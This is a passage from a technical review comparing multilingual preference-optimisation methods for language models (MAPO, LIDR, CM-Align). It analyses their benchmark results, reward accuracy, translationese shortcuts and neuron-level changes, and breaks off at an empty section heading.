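| MathOctopus-7B | 41.2 | 48.7 | 57.4 | 39.5 | 34.4 | 41.6 |
| MetaMathOctopus-7B | 53.0 | 56.7 | 64.7 | 45.5 | 41.6 | 51.6 |
| MistralMathOctopus-7B | 59.0 | 66.0 | 74.6 | 58.0 | 55.4 | 67.3 |
| MathOctopus-13B | 45.8 | 54.3 | 60.1 | 46.0 | 38.4 | 48.5 |
| MetaMathOctopus-13B | 56.3 | 60.7 | 67.0 | 51.4 | 38.5 | 58.0 |

MAPO did best in every row for both tests. On MSVAMP, MathOctopus-7B gained most in languages where it had been weak, rising from 27.7% to 48.8% in Bengali and from 35.9% to 55.2% in Thai.

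The MGSM results are less even. MathOctopus-7B gained only 2.1 points on average, and its English score fell from 52.0% to 45.6%. A drop of that size is close to what chance could produce with 250 problems. But the English score had already fallen to 46.8% after the first round and did not recover, and SFT on correct answers lowered it further, to 43.2%. MGSM problems resemble the GSM8K problems used for the model's original SFT, so training on other problems may have eroded some of what it learned from GSM8K. Of the other four models, only MathOctopus-13B's English score fell, by 0.8 points.

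She and colleagues summarise their results as gains of 16.2 points on MSVAMP, 6.1 on MGSM and 13.3 on the NumGLUE test problems, but these figures come from two models. The MSVAMP and NumGLUE gains are from MathOctopus-7B, and the MGSM gain is from MetaMathOctopus-7B. MistralMathOctopus-7B is a better guide to what one model can gain, with 15.6 points on MSVAMP, 9.3 on MGSM and 13.2 on NumGLUE.

The NumGLUE results for the 13-billion-parameter models look unreliable. The published starting scores are identical to the models' MGSM scores in all ten languages, which suggests a copying error. The paper also gives two starting averages for MetaMathOctopus-7B, 39.2% and 46.3%.

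MathOctopus-7B made most of its MSVAMP gain in the first round of DPO, which brought it to 54.9%. It reached 56.1% after the second round and 57.4% after the third. The first round alone was enough to beat SFT on correct answers on MSVAMP. On NumGLUE, however, one round of MAPO reached 42.3%, compared with 45.4% for SFT on correct answers, and MAPO took the lead only in the third round. MAPO's advantage is clearest on problems unlike those used to build the preference pairs.

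PPO brought MathOctopus-7B to 49.3% on MSVAMP, well below DPO. The PPO run used LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources because it trains only small added matrices and keeps the original weights fixed. In another version of the paper, She and colleagues also report DPO with LoRA. Averaged over the nine languages other than English, DPO with LoRA reached 50.4% on MSVAMP, against 49.0% for PPO. On NumGLUE, PPO scored higher, with 40.9% against 36.9%. The main results therefore reflect how much of the network each method trained as well as the difference between DPO and PPO.

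The comparison with SFT also changes two things at once. MAPO ranks solutions by agreement with English instead of by the answer key, and it trains with DPO instead of SFT. Some of its lead may therefore come from training on rejected answers, as Pang and colleagues' results in English suggest. Running DPO with correct solutions as chosen and wrong ones as rejected would separate the effects of these two changes.

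### Why pairs from the fine-tuning data failed

She et al. tried building preference pairs from the translated GSM8K problems, which were convenient because they had already been used for SFT. Accuracy on MSVAMP was 31.6% with these pairs, compared with 54.9% with pairs from NumGLUE problems. The 54.9% matches the first-round result for MathOctopus-7B, which scored 41.2% before preference optimisation, so training on the GSM8K pairs apparently lowered the model's accuracy by about ten points.

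Their explanation is that SFT had taught the model particular solutions to these problems, so its samples were nearly all alike. They measured this similarity with self-BLEU, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as texts share more wording. For non-English samples, self-BLEU was 0.84 on the fine-tuning problems and 0.60 on the new ones.

When two solutions share almost every word, the translation score can rank them only by incidental differences, such as a synonym or a reordered clause. DPO then teaches the model to prefer the higher-scoring wording. The failure also fits Razin and colleagues' finding that DPO can make chosen answers less probable when the two answers in a pair are similar, but She and colleagues didn't test that explanation and attribute the failure to overfitting.

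This limits the sources of problems the method can use. The problems must be new enough to the model that its attempts differ in substance, but easy enough that some attempts succeed.

### Agreement is not correctness

The score measures how well a solution agrees with the English one, not whether the English one is correct. If the model had answered 182 − 166 = 16 in English, the wrong Chinese solution to the mashed-potato problem would have scored well and a correct one badly. DPO would then have trained the model to repeat the English mistake in Chinese.

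Such cases can't have been rare. Before training, MathOctopus-7B solved only 46.9% of the NumGLUE test problems in English. If the training problems were about as hard, more than half of its first English anchors were wrong.

MAPO may still work because wrong solutions vary more than correct ones. A wrong English solution will often resemble none of the target-language solutions in particular, so ranking them against it gives a nearly random order. Ranking them against a correct English solution consistently puts the correct ones higher. Over thousands of pairs, this consistent signal can outweigh the noise. The method fails when the model makes the same mistake in both languages, for example by misreading a phrase in the same way.

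Two of She and colleagues' results fit this account better than the idea that the other languages simply catch up with English. The preference pairs contained no English answers, yet MathOctopus-7B's English accuracy on MSVAMP rose from 46.4% to 58.4%. When Spanish replaced English as the anchor, one round of training raised MetaMathOctopus-7B from 53.0% to 59.9%, compared with 61.1% when English was the anchor. She and colleagues attribute the English gain to a more consistent understanding of reasoning across languages. They don't report reward accuracy, which here is the share of pairs in which the correct solution scores higher than the wrong one. That figure would help to decide between the two explanations.

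The score can also misjudge solutions when the English anchor is correct. Suppose the anchor has 40 tokens. One Thai solution follows the same steps but gets the final number wrong, so 38 tokens have a loss of 0.8 each and the two tokens of the final number have a loss of 6 each, for an average of 1.06. Another Thai solution reaches the right number by a different valid method, which makes the English wording harder to predict throughout and raises the average loss to 1.8. The wrong solution has the lower loss and so scores better, because the final number is only a small part of the text.

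Answers in the wrong language are another possible weakness. A translation model may well copy English input, so a solution written in English could score highly as an answer to a Thai problem. She et al. do not report how many such answers there were.

### The answer consistency ratio

To check that training had brought the languages closer together, She and colleagues used the translation score itself and a second measure, the answer consistency ratio (ACR):

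$$\text{ACR} = \frac{|m \cap n|}{|n|}$$

Here *m* is the set of questions the model answers correctly in English, and *n*, which earlier stood for the number of samples, is the set it answers correctly in the target language. If a model solves 60 of 100 problems in English and 40 in Swahili, with 36 solved in both, the ACR is 36/40, or 90%.

After MAPO training, the ACR rose in all nine languages. She et al. conclude that the gains come from questions the model also answers correctly in English.

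The ratio is weaker evidence than its name suggests. It rises with English accuracy even if success in Swahili is unrelated to success in English. In that case, the expected ACR would equal the English accuracy, which rose by 12 points on MSVAMP for MathOctopus-7B. The ratio also leaves out every question the model gets wrong in the target language, so it can't detect an English mistake copied into Swahili. It can even fall when the model improves. If the model in the example learned to solve ten more problems in Swahili, four of which it also solves in English, its ACR would fall from 90% to 80%.

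She and colleagues also tracked MathOctopus-7B during training. Within 100 steps of DPO, it overtook both GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 13-billion-parameter MathOctopus on MSVAMP. After that, accuracy stayed fairly stable while the ACR kept rising.

### What changes inside the model

Zhang, Lai and colleagues, including several of MAPO's creators, compared the neurons of two of the models before and after training. A neuron is a single unit of the network, and they counted it as active when its output was positive. They measured how often each neuron was active while the model processed answers in each of ten languages, then sorted the neurons into three groups. Language-specific neurons are highly active in one language, language-related neurons in two to nine, and general neurons in all ten.

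As a check, Zhang, Lai and colleagues switched off each language's specific and related neurons in MistralMathOctopus before MAPO training. They reported that accuracy on MGSM fell by 53 percentage points in Japanese and 42 in Russian when that language's neurons were off, but by only 1 in English and 2 in Swahili. They describe the effect on other languages as small, which is true of most combinations, but switching off the Bengali neurons lowered accuracy by 40 points in Thai and 36 in Bengali. An answer also had to be in the right language to count as correct, so part of each drop may come from the model switching languages rather than reasoning worse.

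After MAPO training, the model had fewer language-specific neurons and more language-related and general ones. In the middle layers, where earlier research locates language-independent reasoning, the number of general neurons rose substantially. In the later layers that prepare the output, language-related neurons partly replaced language-specific ones, and the final layer gained general neurons. Zhang, Lai and colleagues interpret these changes as a shift towards mechanisms that the languages share.

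The changes were small relative to the neuron counts before training. Training on only Chinese and German pairs left those two languages with an average of 37 fewer specific neurons and 232 more related ones. Before training, languages other than English averaged 613 specific and 2,006 related neurons.

The other languages changed almost as much, losing 36 specific neurons and gaining 205 related ones, and their accuracy improved too. The table shows MGSM accuracy (%) for MistralMathOctopus after training with pairs in different languages.

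| Languages of the preference pairs | Average of ten languages | French | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 57.8 | 56.8 | 75.6 |
| Chinese | 64.1 | 68.8 | 78.4 |
| Chinese, German | 63.6 | 69.2 | 75.2 |
| Swahili, Thai | 64.7 | 70.4 | 77.6 |
| Chinese, Spanish, Russian | 63.7 | 69.6 | 76.8 |
| All nine, including French | 62.0 | 61.2 | 76.4 |

French improved by 12 to 14 points when the training contained no French, but by only 4.4 when it did. The number of pairs may explain some of the difference. The nine-language run had 1,000 steps of 16 pairs each, which allowed fewer than 1,800 pairs per language. On MSVAMP, this lighter LoRA training produced much smaller gains, with Chinese pairs raising the average from 64.4% to 65.9%.

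These results make it unlikely that MAPO works mainly by teaching each language separately to match English. Much of what the model learns seems to be a general way of solving or setting out problems, which carries over to languages that were not in the pairs. Zhang, Lai and colleagues suggest that the newly shared neurons cause the improvement in those languages. But they show only that the two occur together, and other kinds of mathematics training might change the neurons in the same way.

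## Preferring translated English answers to native ones

Yang and colleagues designed Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding (LIDR) for open-ended questions as well as mathematics. The method assumes that the model's English answer is better than its answer in the target language, so it does not use MAPO's scoring. It translates the English answer into the target language and marks the translation as chosen.

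### How LIDR builds its pairs

Suppose the training prompts include "How can I sleep better?" in English and Russian. The model answers both versions, then translates its English answer into Russian and its Russian answer into English. Each prompt now has two answers in its own language, one native and one translated. Native here means only that the model wrote the answer directly in response to the prompt. The four answers make two preference pairs:

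| Prompt | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| English, *x*ₑ | Native English answer, *y*ₑ | Russian answer translated into English, *y*ₙ→ₑ |
| Russian, *x*ₙ | English answer translated into Russian, *y*ₑ→ₙ | Native Russian answer, *y*ₙ |

With several target languages, each prompt gives one pair per target language and one English pair, whose rejected answer comes from a random target language. Yang et al. used 1,000 prompts in English, Spanish, Russian, German and French, which makes 5,000 pairs per round.

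The loss is the DPO loss plus the length-normalised likelihood term, with β = 0.1 and α = 1. After one pass through the pairs, the trained model answers the same prompts again, translates its new answers and trains on the new pairs. It also serves as the reference model for the new round. The main experiments used two rounds on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

### The premise as an inequality

Let *q*ₑ be the quality of the English answer, *q*ₙ the quality of the native target-language answer, and *t* the quality that the English answer loses in translation. The target-language pair is in the right order if

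$$t < q_e - q_n$$

so translation must cost less than the gap between the two original answers. The English pair is safer. Its rejected answer loses some quality *u* on the way into English, so the order is right whenever *q*ₑ > *q*ₙ − *u*, which can hold even if the native answer was slightly better to begin with.

To test the premise, Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 score answers to 100 prompts in each language from 0 to 10. The native English answers averaged 9.60, and the gap and loss in this table are differences from that score. The last column gives reward accuracy, here the share of pairs in which GPT-4 preferred the chosen answer in a direct comparison.

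| Language | Native | Translated from English | Gap, *q*ₑ − *q*ₙ | Loss, *t* | Reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 8.34 | 9.32 | 1.26 | 0.28 | 57% |
| French | 6.43 | 9.17 | 3.17 | 0.43 | 60% |
| Italian | 6.66 | 8.72 | 2.94 | 0.88 | 57% |
| German | 4.69 | 8.96 | 4.91 | 0.64 | 70% |
| Russian | 2.21 | 7.75 | 7.39 | 1.85 | 74% |
| Japanese | 0.76 | 7.89 | 8.84 | 1.71 | 79% |

On average, the inequality holds in all six languages, by the smallest margin in Spanish. The gaps and losses are rough estimates because they compare scores across languages. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Evaluators are Biased across Languages* that AI evaluators score identical content significantly differently depending on its language. Comparing the native and translated scores within one language avoids this problem, as Yang et al. point out.

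But the premise holds much less well for the individual pairs used in training. Reward accuracy was 72% for the English pairs and between 57% and 79% for the rest. With 100 pairs per language, the 57% for Spanish and Italian could easily reflect accuracy no better than chance. Taken at face value, it means 43 of every 100 Spanish pairs train the model towards the worse answer. The true number may be lower, since some of the 43 could be ties, and Yang et al. don't explain how they counted ties.

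### How much of the gap is the wrong language

A native score of 0.76 out of 10 in Japanese is suspiciously low for a model that scores 9.60 in English. GPT-4's instructions listed using the right language as the first criterion for a good answer, and Yang and colleagues note that the model often answered Japanese and Russian prompts in the wrong language. They don't report how often this happened, or what the answers in the right language scored.

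Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, tested an instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B on other prompts. Only 28% of its answers to Russian prompts and 14% of those to Japanese prompts were entirely in the right language, compared with 73% for Spanish. If the Russian rate applied here and GPT-4 gave every off-target answer a zero, the overall average of 2.21 would mean that answers written in Russian averaged 7.9 (2.21/0.28). That is slightly above the 7.75 for translated answers, so answering in the wrong language could explain the whole Russian gap. The same calculation gives 5.4 for Japanese, which would leave a real difference in quality. For German it gives an impossible 25 out of 10, so these rates can't carry over exactly.

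The translations into English are consistent with this. The native answers in the six languages average 4.8, but a sample of them scored 8.03 after the model translated it into English. Translation can't usually add much to an answer's content, but it can turn an answer that GPT-4 penalised for being in English into an acceptable answer to an English prompt. Some of the rise may also come from GPT-4 scoring English text more generously.

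Off-target answers therefore probably account for most of the Russian gap and much of the Japanese one. The pairs are still useful, since a user who writes in Russian wants an answer in Russian. But a single LIDR pair mixes the choice of language with the quality of the answer. Lee and colleagues separate the two in CRPO's four-answer ranking.

It also limits how far the results apply to newer models. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues found in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model kept to the right language in 10% of its answers when that language was Japanese, 31% when it was German and 77% when it was Russian. For its successor, Llama 3.1, the average over 15 languages was 99%. LIDR would gain very little from correcting the language of a model like that.

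### Results on open questions

The table shows the win rate (%) of each version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct against GPT-4 Turbo on X-AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as judge. The SFT model was trained to reproduce the English answers it had translated into the other languages, and its training included no rejected answers.

| Version | English | Spanish | Russian | German | French | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
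| Before training | 24.9 | 18.1 | 7.8 | 8.7 | 14.2 | 14.7 |
| SFT on translated answers | 21.9 | 19.0 | 15.9 | 16.7 | 18.2 | 18.3 |
| LIDR, round 1 | 30.1 | 21.8 | 18.0 | 16.9 | 17.5 | 20.9 |
| LIDR, round 2 | 34.1 | 21.2 | 19.3 | 16.0 | 20.3 | 22.2 |

LIDR's lead over SFT comes largely from English. In the other four languages, SFT raised the average from 12.2% to 17.4% and LIDR raised it to 19.2%, so imitating the translations achieved about three quarters of LIDR's gain. In German, SFT finished slightly ahead. Besides leaving out the rejected answers, SFT differed from LIDR by making three passes through the data at a learning rate 20 times as high.

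The English gain is harder to explain because the chosen English answers are the model's own, so it has no better answers to imitate. Yang and colleagues attribute the gain to the rejected answers, which show the model faults to avoid. The win rates are not length-controlled and the paper does not report answer lengths, so longer answers may account for part of the gain.

Yang et al. describe the result as comparable to 70-billion-parameter models. The average score of 22.2% is close to the 23.2% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, but that larger model scored only about 9% in Russian and German, where it was probably often answering in English. It was well ahead in English, Spanish and French.

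Alibaba's Qwen2-7B-Instruct rarely answers in the wrong language, so it is a better test of whether LIDR improves the answers themselves. Its average rose from 16.0% to 20.4% and then 21.9%, compared with 17.7% for SFT. The gain in Russian was 6 points, about half of Llama's, while the gain in English was again about 10. LIDR evidently improves the answers as well as correcting their language, though the improvement outside English is modest.

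The Llama model also improved in Chinese, which was not among the training languages. After the first round, it won 37.4% of direct comparisons with the original model, lost 5.2% and tied the rest. Much of this improvement could come from the model answering Chinese prompts in English less often. But Qwen2 also improved in Chinese, winning 33.9% and losing 12.2%, so some of the improvement in quality seems to transfer too.

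Results varied widely among lower-resource languages. With GPT-4o as judge, two rounds of training on English, Thai, Bengali and Swahili raised Llama's win rate from 2.8% to 28.1% in Thai, but only from 1.1% to 4.5% in Bengali and from 1.0% to 2.1% in Swahili. When Google Translate translated the answers instead, the win rates were 29.1%, 6.0% and 3.5%. Better translation helped a little, but it couldn't make up for how poorly the model writes Swahili.

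Scores on four translated multiple-choice tests hardly changed. The MMLU average, for example, rose from 56.7% to 56.9%. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that LIDR does not harm the model's knowledge, but it also shows that LIDR does not add to it.

### Results in mathematics

For mathematics, Yang et al. translated the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K with Google Translate and told the model which language to answer in. They kept only the problems the model had solved correctly in English. This filter guards against copying English mistakes, but it requires an answer key, which LIDR doesn't otherwise need.

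The table gives average MGSM accuracy (%). The training languages were English, Spanish, Russian, German and French, and the untrained languages were Japanese, Swahili, Thai, Chinese and Bengali.

| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Training languages | Untrained languages |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.5 | 31.8 |
| SFT on translated solutions | 59.4 | 36.7 |
| MAPO, same amount of training data | 61.3 | 41.8 |
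| LIDR, round 1 | 61.8 | 45.8 |
| LIDR, round 2 | 63.2 | 48.1 |

These gains are better evidence of improved answers than the win rates, because MGSM accepts a correct number whatever language the answer is written in. In Japanese, accuracy rose from 28.4% to 47.6% while the share of answers in the wrong language fell from 28.0% to 0.4%, but the switch to Japanese can't have raised the score directly. English accuracy rose by only 2 points, which is well within chance for 250 problems.

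LIDR's lead over MAPO is small in the training languages and clearer in the untrained ones. The paper doesn't say whether MAPO's pairs also passed through the answer-key filter. MGSM problems come from the same source as the training problems, so these results don't show how well either method carries over to other kinds of mathematics.

### Why the gains shrink

Yang and colleagues also compared each round's model directly with the one before it. The table shows the percentage of comparisons the newer Llama model won minus the percentage it lost.

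| Round | English | Spanish | Russian | German | French | Chinese (untrained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.3 | 23.4 | 61.5 | 57.6 | 34.0 | 32.2 |
| 2 | 14.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 3.7 | 9.2 | 22.4 |

The inequality explains most of this pattern. The average advantage of the chosen answer is *q*ₑ − *t* − *q*ₙ, which shrinks as successful training raises *q*ₙ. As native answers catch up with translated ones, more pairs are in the wrong order, and these cancel out the correctly ordered pairs. After the first round, reward accuracy for German and Russian fell to about the level of Spanish and French. It also fell sharply for Japanese, which was not a training language. Yang et al. attribute the drop in Japanese to fewer off-target answers.

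The English gain matters for repeated rounds because better English answers raise *q*ₑ and restore some of the advantage. SFT lowered the model's English score, so each repeated round of SFT would start from worse English answers.

The procedure cannot detect when translated answers stop being better than native ones. In the Spanish scores above, if the native answers improved by one point while *q*ₑ and *t* stayed the same, the translations would be worse on average, but LIDR would still mark them as chosen. Yang et al. call their reward signal coarse, and their later paper *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) replaces it with scores derived from a model already trained on English preferences.

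### The translation shortcut

In every target-language pair, the chosen answer is a translation and the rejected one is not, but GPT-4 judged the chosen answer to be better only 57% to 79% of the time. If translated Russian has recognisable traits, such as English word order or oven temperatures in Fahrenheit, the model can reduce the loss by producing more of them without giving better advice. The likelihood term further encourages the model to produce these traits.

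Other ways of building pairs avoid this. When English preference pairs are translated, both answers are translations, and in MAPO both are native. LIDR's English pairs reverse the preference, since the rejected answer is the translated one. Training on them therefore rewards avoiding translationese in English but not in Russian.

The risk probably grows with each round. In the first round, many rejected answers are in the wrong language, so the model can lower its loss by learning something useful, such as to answer in Russian. Once it does that reliably, the most consistent remaining difference between chosen and rejected answers is that the chosen ones have the traits of translations. Second-round gains hold up best in English and Chinese, where training never marked a translation as chosen, which fits this explanation. The evidence is only suggestive, because English pairs had fairly high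 reward accuracy from the start and the model may still have been switching from English to Chinese when answering Chinese prompts.

Yang and colleagues discuss translationese mainly as a threat to their evaluation. They argue that the model's own translations differ from the machine translations in the tests, and they cite earlier research in which language models translated fluently and naturally. However, they do not measure translationese in the model's answers before and after training. They accept in their limitations section that the translated answers may contain artefacts that lower quality.

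When the X-AlpacaEval test was repeated with GPT-4o as judge, Llama's average rose from 19.8% to 31.0% and 32.0%. The gains therefore don't depend on one judge, but a second judge is little help if both favour translated text. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026) reports that language models mostly prefer machine-translated Swedish sentences to human translations, and *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) deals with the same kind of bias in AI judges.

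In *CM-Align*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) also object that LIDR can introduce translation errors and translationese into the training data. In their mathematics tests, LIDR lowered a smaller model's average score. LIDR's chosen answers are also not fully on-policy. In *CroCo*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) sampled both answers in each pair from the target-language prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and found that answers from other sources reduced the benefit.

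Translating each rejected answer into English and back could test for the shortcut. Both answers would then show signs of translation, so any remaining gain would have to come from something else. Readers fluent in the target language could also compare the model's answers before and after training, a check that neither GPT-4 nor GPT-4o can replace.

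## Choosing the English reference and measuring agreement with it

MAPO and LIDR can both copy mistakes from the English answer, and MAPO's translation score barely changes when the final number is wrong. Zhang and colleagues designed CM-Align to address both weaknesses. It chooses the English answer from many candidates and measures agreement with it differently for mathematics, code and open questions.

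### CM-Align step by step

Each training prompt exists in English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Russian, with GPT-4o as the translator. The procedure has five steps:

1. The model writes 30 answers to the prompt in each language.
2. The English answer that agrees most with the other 29 becomes the reference.
3. In each language, the answer closest to the reference becomes the chosen answer and the one furthest from it becomes the rejected answer.
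4. Prompts that offer no usable contrast drop out, for example when every answer ends in the same number.
5. The model trains on the remaining pairs with DPO, plus a likelihood term for mathematics and code.

In mathematics, a solution agrees with the English reference if it gives the same final number, however it is worded. Suppose that 18 of the 30 English solutions to the mashed-potato problem give 348, seven give 16 and five give other numbers. One of the solutions giving 348 becomes the reference. If 12 Chinese solutions give 348 and 18 give 16, the chosen answer is one that gives 348 and the rejected answer is one that gives 16.

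Even final numbers depend a little on language. The published code takes the last number in the text and treats a point as a decimal point, so a Spanish answer of 1.200 (twelve hundred) becomes 1.2. As printed, the code also drops the digit before a comma, which turns an English 1,200 into 200. Neither problem affects whole numbers below 1,000.

For code, the procedure removes comments, gives variables neutral names and standardises the layout, so a Spanish variable name doesn't count as a difference. The score is a weighted average of CodeBLEU (70%), which measures overlap in tokens and program structure, and CodeBERTScore (30%), which compares the programs using a language model trained on code. The procedure doesn't run the programs, so two correct ones that use different algorithms can score low.

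For open questions, an embedding model turns each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The score is the cosine similarity of two such vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated.

The sampling takes a lot of compute. Building the pairs for the 4,500 mathematics problems requires 675,000 answers, although the model trains on the pairs for only one round.

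### What the vote adds

Voting relies on the assumption that wrong solutions vary more than correct ones, and MAPO probably does too. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (2024) describes an earlier use of voting in English. It reports large gains from training 8-billion-parameter Llama models to prefer consistent answers to inconsistent ones, without an answer key.

Zhang and colleagues tested the vote on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by changing how they picked the English reference. MGSM accuracy is averaged over ten languages.

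| English reference | References that are correct (%) | MGSM accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 58.8 |
| One English answer at random | 81.0 | 62.0 |
| Winner of the vote | 90.8 | 65.1 |
| Known correct answer | 100 | 65.8 |

The vote removed about half of the wrong references and brought accuracy to within one percentage point of the result with known correct answers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the most consistent reference also helped on tasks without a final number to count. Compared with a random reference, it raised the share of programs that passed their tests from 43.5% to 47.4%, and the length-controlled win rate on OMGEval from 39.1% to 42.8%.

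Agreement is only indirect evidence of correctness, because a majority vote will select a misreading if the model repeats it in most of its samples. In *GLaPE* (2024), correct answers had higher average self-consistency than wrong ones on all eight datasets, but the gap ranged from 5 to 43 points. On the dataset with the narrowest gap, correct answers averaged 95.4% and wrong ones 90.6%.

Zhang and colleagues also used two stronger models, Qwen2.5-Math with 7 and 72 billion parameters, to write the answers for training Llama-3.2-3B. MGSM accuracy rose to 68.3% with the smaller model and 67.8% with the larger one. Both results exceed the 65.8% from known correct references, so more accurate references can't fully explain the gains. The stronger models' solutions were probably better examples to learn from, even though they were not on-policy.

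### Whether the reference has to be English

A vote can also use answers in other languages. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026), in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, compared three sources for the vote, using reinforcement learning instead of preference pairs. The model translates each English question itself and writes 32 answers per language. The reward for each answer is the logarithm of the share of reference answers with the same final number.

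If 24 of the 32 English answers are 348, a Thai answer of 348 scores log 0.75, or about −0.29. With English as the reference, the share of matching answers can't fall below 0.01, so a number that appears in none of the English answers scores log 0.01, or about −4.6. A divided English vote therefore gives a weaker signal than a unanimous one, whereas CM-Align treats the winning answer as correct however narrow its lead.

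The table shows average MGSM accuracy (%) for two sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Source of the reference answers | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 33.1 | 44.2 |
| The same language as the prompt | 38.7 | 48.8 |
| English | 40.4 | 61.0 |
| All languages combined | 40.9 | 59.6 |

Using English as the reference raised the larger model's score by 12 points more than using the prompt's own language did, but the difference was less than 2 points for the smaller model. Before training, the larger model, which has 7 billion parameters, solved 78.6% of problems in English and at most 60.4% in any other language, while the smaller model solved 52.4% in English and 48.8% in Spanish. These scores suggest that English is a much better reference when the model is far stronger in English than in other languages. Combining all languages worked about as well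 as using English for both models, so a developer who doubts the English answers can combine languages with little loss in performance.

For questions of fact, pooling answers across languages may be better than relying on one. In *CALM* (2025), a majority vote across languages was more accurate than English, Chinese or French alone. In *Cross-Lingual Consensus*, Soegeng, Sutanto and Nguyen (2026) choose the reference language separately for each cultural question. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model answers the question several times in English and in the local language, and the language with the more consistent answers supplies the reference for the other.

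After fine-tuning on these references, the model's score on English versions of cultural questions rose from 53.6% to 58.9%. Choosing references at random gave 55.9%, so selecting for consistency helped. The average score in local languages stayed at about 46%, so the method was better at transferring local knowledge into English than English knowledge into local languages.

### Final numbers against embeddings

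A good reference is of little use if agreement with it is measured poorly. When Zhang and colleagues built the mathematics pairs for Llama-3.2-3B by comparing embeddings instead of final numbers, MGSM accuracy fell from 65.1% to 57.8%, slightly below the results with random pairs (58.7%) and without training (58.8%). For code, embeddings gave 35.1%, which was better than no training (29.4%) but far below the 47.4% from code similarity.

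The likely reason is that a right and a wrong solution to the same problem are about the same people, objects and quantities. Their embeddings can be almost identical even though one solution adds where the other subtracts.

Embeddings can still help in mathematics if they compare smaller units. *Learn Globally, Speak Locally* uses reinforcement learning to reward similarity to English, both for the whole answer and for each reasoning step. The whole-answer reward improved MGSM accuracy but slightly lowered accuracy on the English GSM8K, and adding the step-by-step reward improved the multilingual results further. Plain cosine similarity did worse than a version that required similarity to the matching English text to exceed similarity to unrelated text by a margin.

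### Reward accuracy

Zhang and colleagues used an answer key to check the mathematics pairs from several methods. They counted a pair as accurate only if its chosen answer was right and its rejected answer was wrong. The table gives reward accuracy (%) by this standard, averaged over the five training languages.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 13.9 | 12.8 | 9.1 |
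| MAPO | 6.7 | 17.2 | 12.9 |
| LIDR | 19.6 | 17.5 | 15.3 |
| CM-Align, reference chosen by vote | 91.7 | 78.9 | 89.2 |
| CM-Align, reference known to be correct | 100 | 100 | 100 |

MAPO's 6.7% is the share of its pairs that are accurate, meaning that the preferred answer is right and the rejected one is wrong. The other 93.3% includes pairs in the wrong order, but also pairs with two right answers or two wrong ones, which are very common. If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, two random answers form an accurate pair with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%. For a problem that the model solves nine times in ten, it is 9%.

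These ties are common among the random pairs. Since the order within each pair is arbitrary, about as many must be reversed as accurate. Only 9% to 14% are accurate, so roughly 72% to 82% contain two right answers or two wrong ones. Training on two right answers does no obvious harm, but it can't teach the model to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

CM-Align filters out many of these pairs, and its high figures follow almost directly from how it builds the rest. The chosen answer has the same final number as the reference and the rejected answer has a different one, so a pair is accurate exactly when the reference is correct. This explains why the figure is 100% with known correct references, and why the 91.7% for Llama-3.2-3B is so close to the 90.8% accuracy of its voted references. For Llama-3-8B, the 78.9% implies that about one pair in five came from a wrong reference.

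The table therefore reflects both the effect of the filter and how well each method ranks solutions. MAPO's score could rank every correct solution above every incorrect one and still have a low figure, because on many problems the model's solutions are all correct or all incorrect. Testing every method on the same pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution would compare the scores more fairly.

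Reward accuracy also poorly predicts the size of the final gain. For Llama-3-8B, it was 79% with CM-Align and 17% with MAPO, but the resulting MGSM averages were 61.2% and 60.2%.

### Agreement on open questions and facts

Open questions have no answer key, so Zhang and colleagues could not calculate reward accuracy for them. The most consistent English answer is also the most typical one. If 29 answers about insomnia give the usual advice and one mentions that the user's medicine can disturb sleep, that one may score lowest even though it is the best. The ablation on OMGEval suggests that a typical answer is still a better reference than a random one on average.

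von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026), in *PolyFact*, tested CM-Align on factual questions with two 7-billion-parameter models. FriendliAI's *Qwen 2.5 CM Align*, the page for one of the trained models, gives the set-up. The model wrote only four answers per language, and an embedding model called LaBSE both picked the English reference and measured agreement with it.

On free-form factual questions, OLMo-2, which learned mostly from English text, gained 11.8 percentage points in the training languages and 8.9 in languages it had not trained on. Qwen2.5, which had more multilingual training, gained 5.6 and 3.2. As in the experiments of Elhady and colleagues, the model that depended more on English benefited more from it. But Qwen2.5 lost 2.0 points on a broader knowledge test in high-resource languages and 3.2 in low-resource ones. According to the model page, the method can reward fluent but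 wrong answers and make factual mistakes more uniform across languages.

Similarity in meaning to the English reference is also a doubtful goal when the right answer depends on the country. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) cautions that semantic similarity may not fully capture differences in cultural knowledge.

A more immediate danger is that the closest match to an English answer may be another English answer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that a reward from multilingual embeddings can favour text that mixes languages or uses the wrong one. To counter this when training a model to write Tibetan, they add a second reward for using Tibetan script. CM-Align has no such check for open questions,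 though its OMGEval win rates rose in every target language after its single round of training.

### Comparing internal representations

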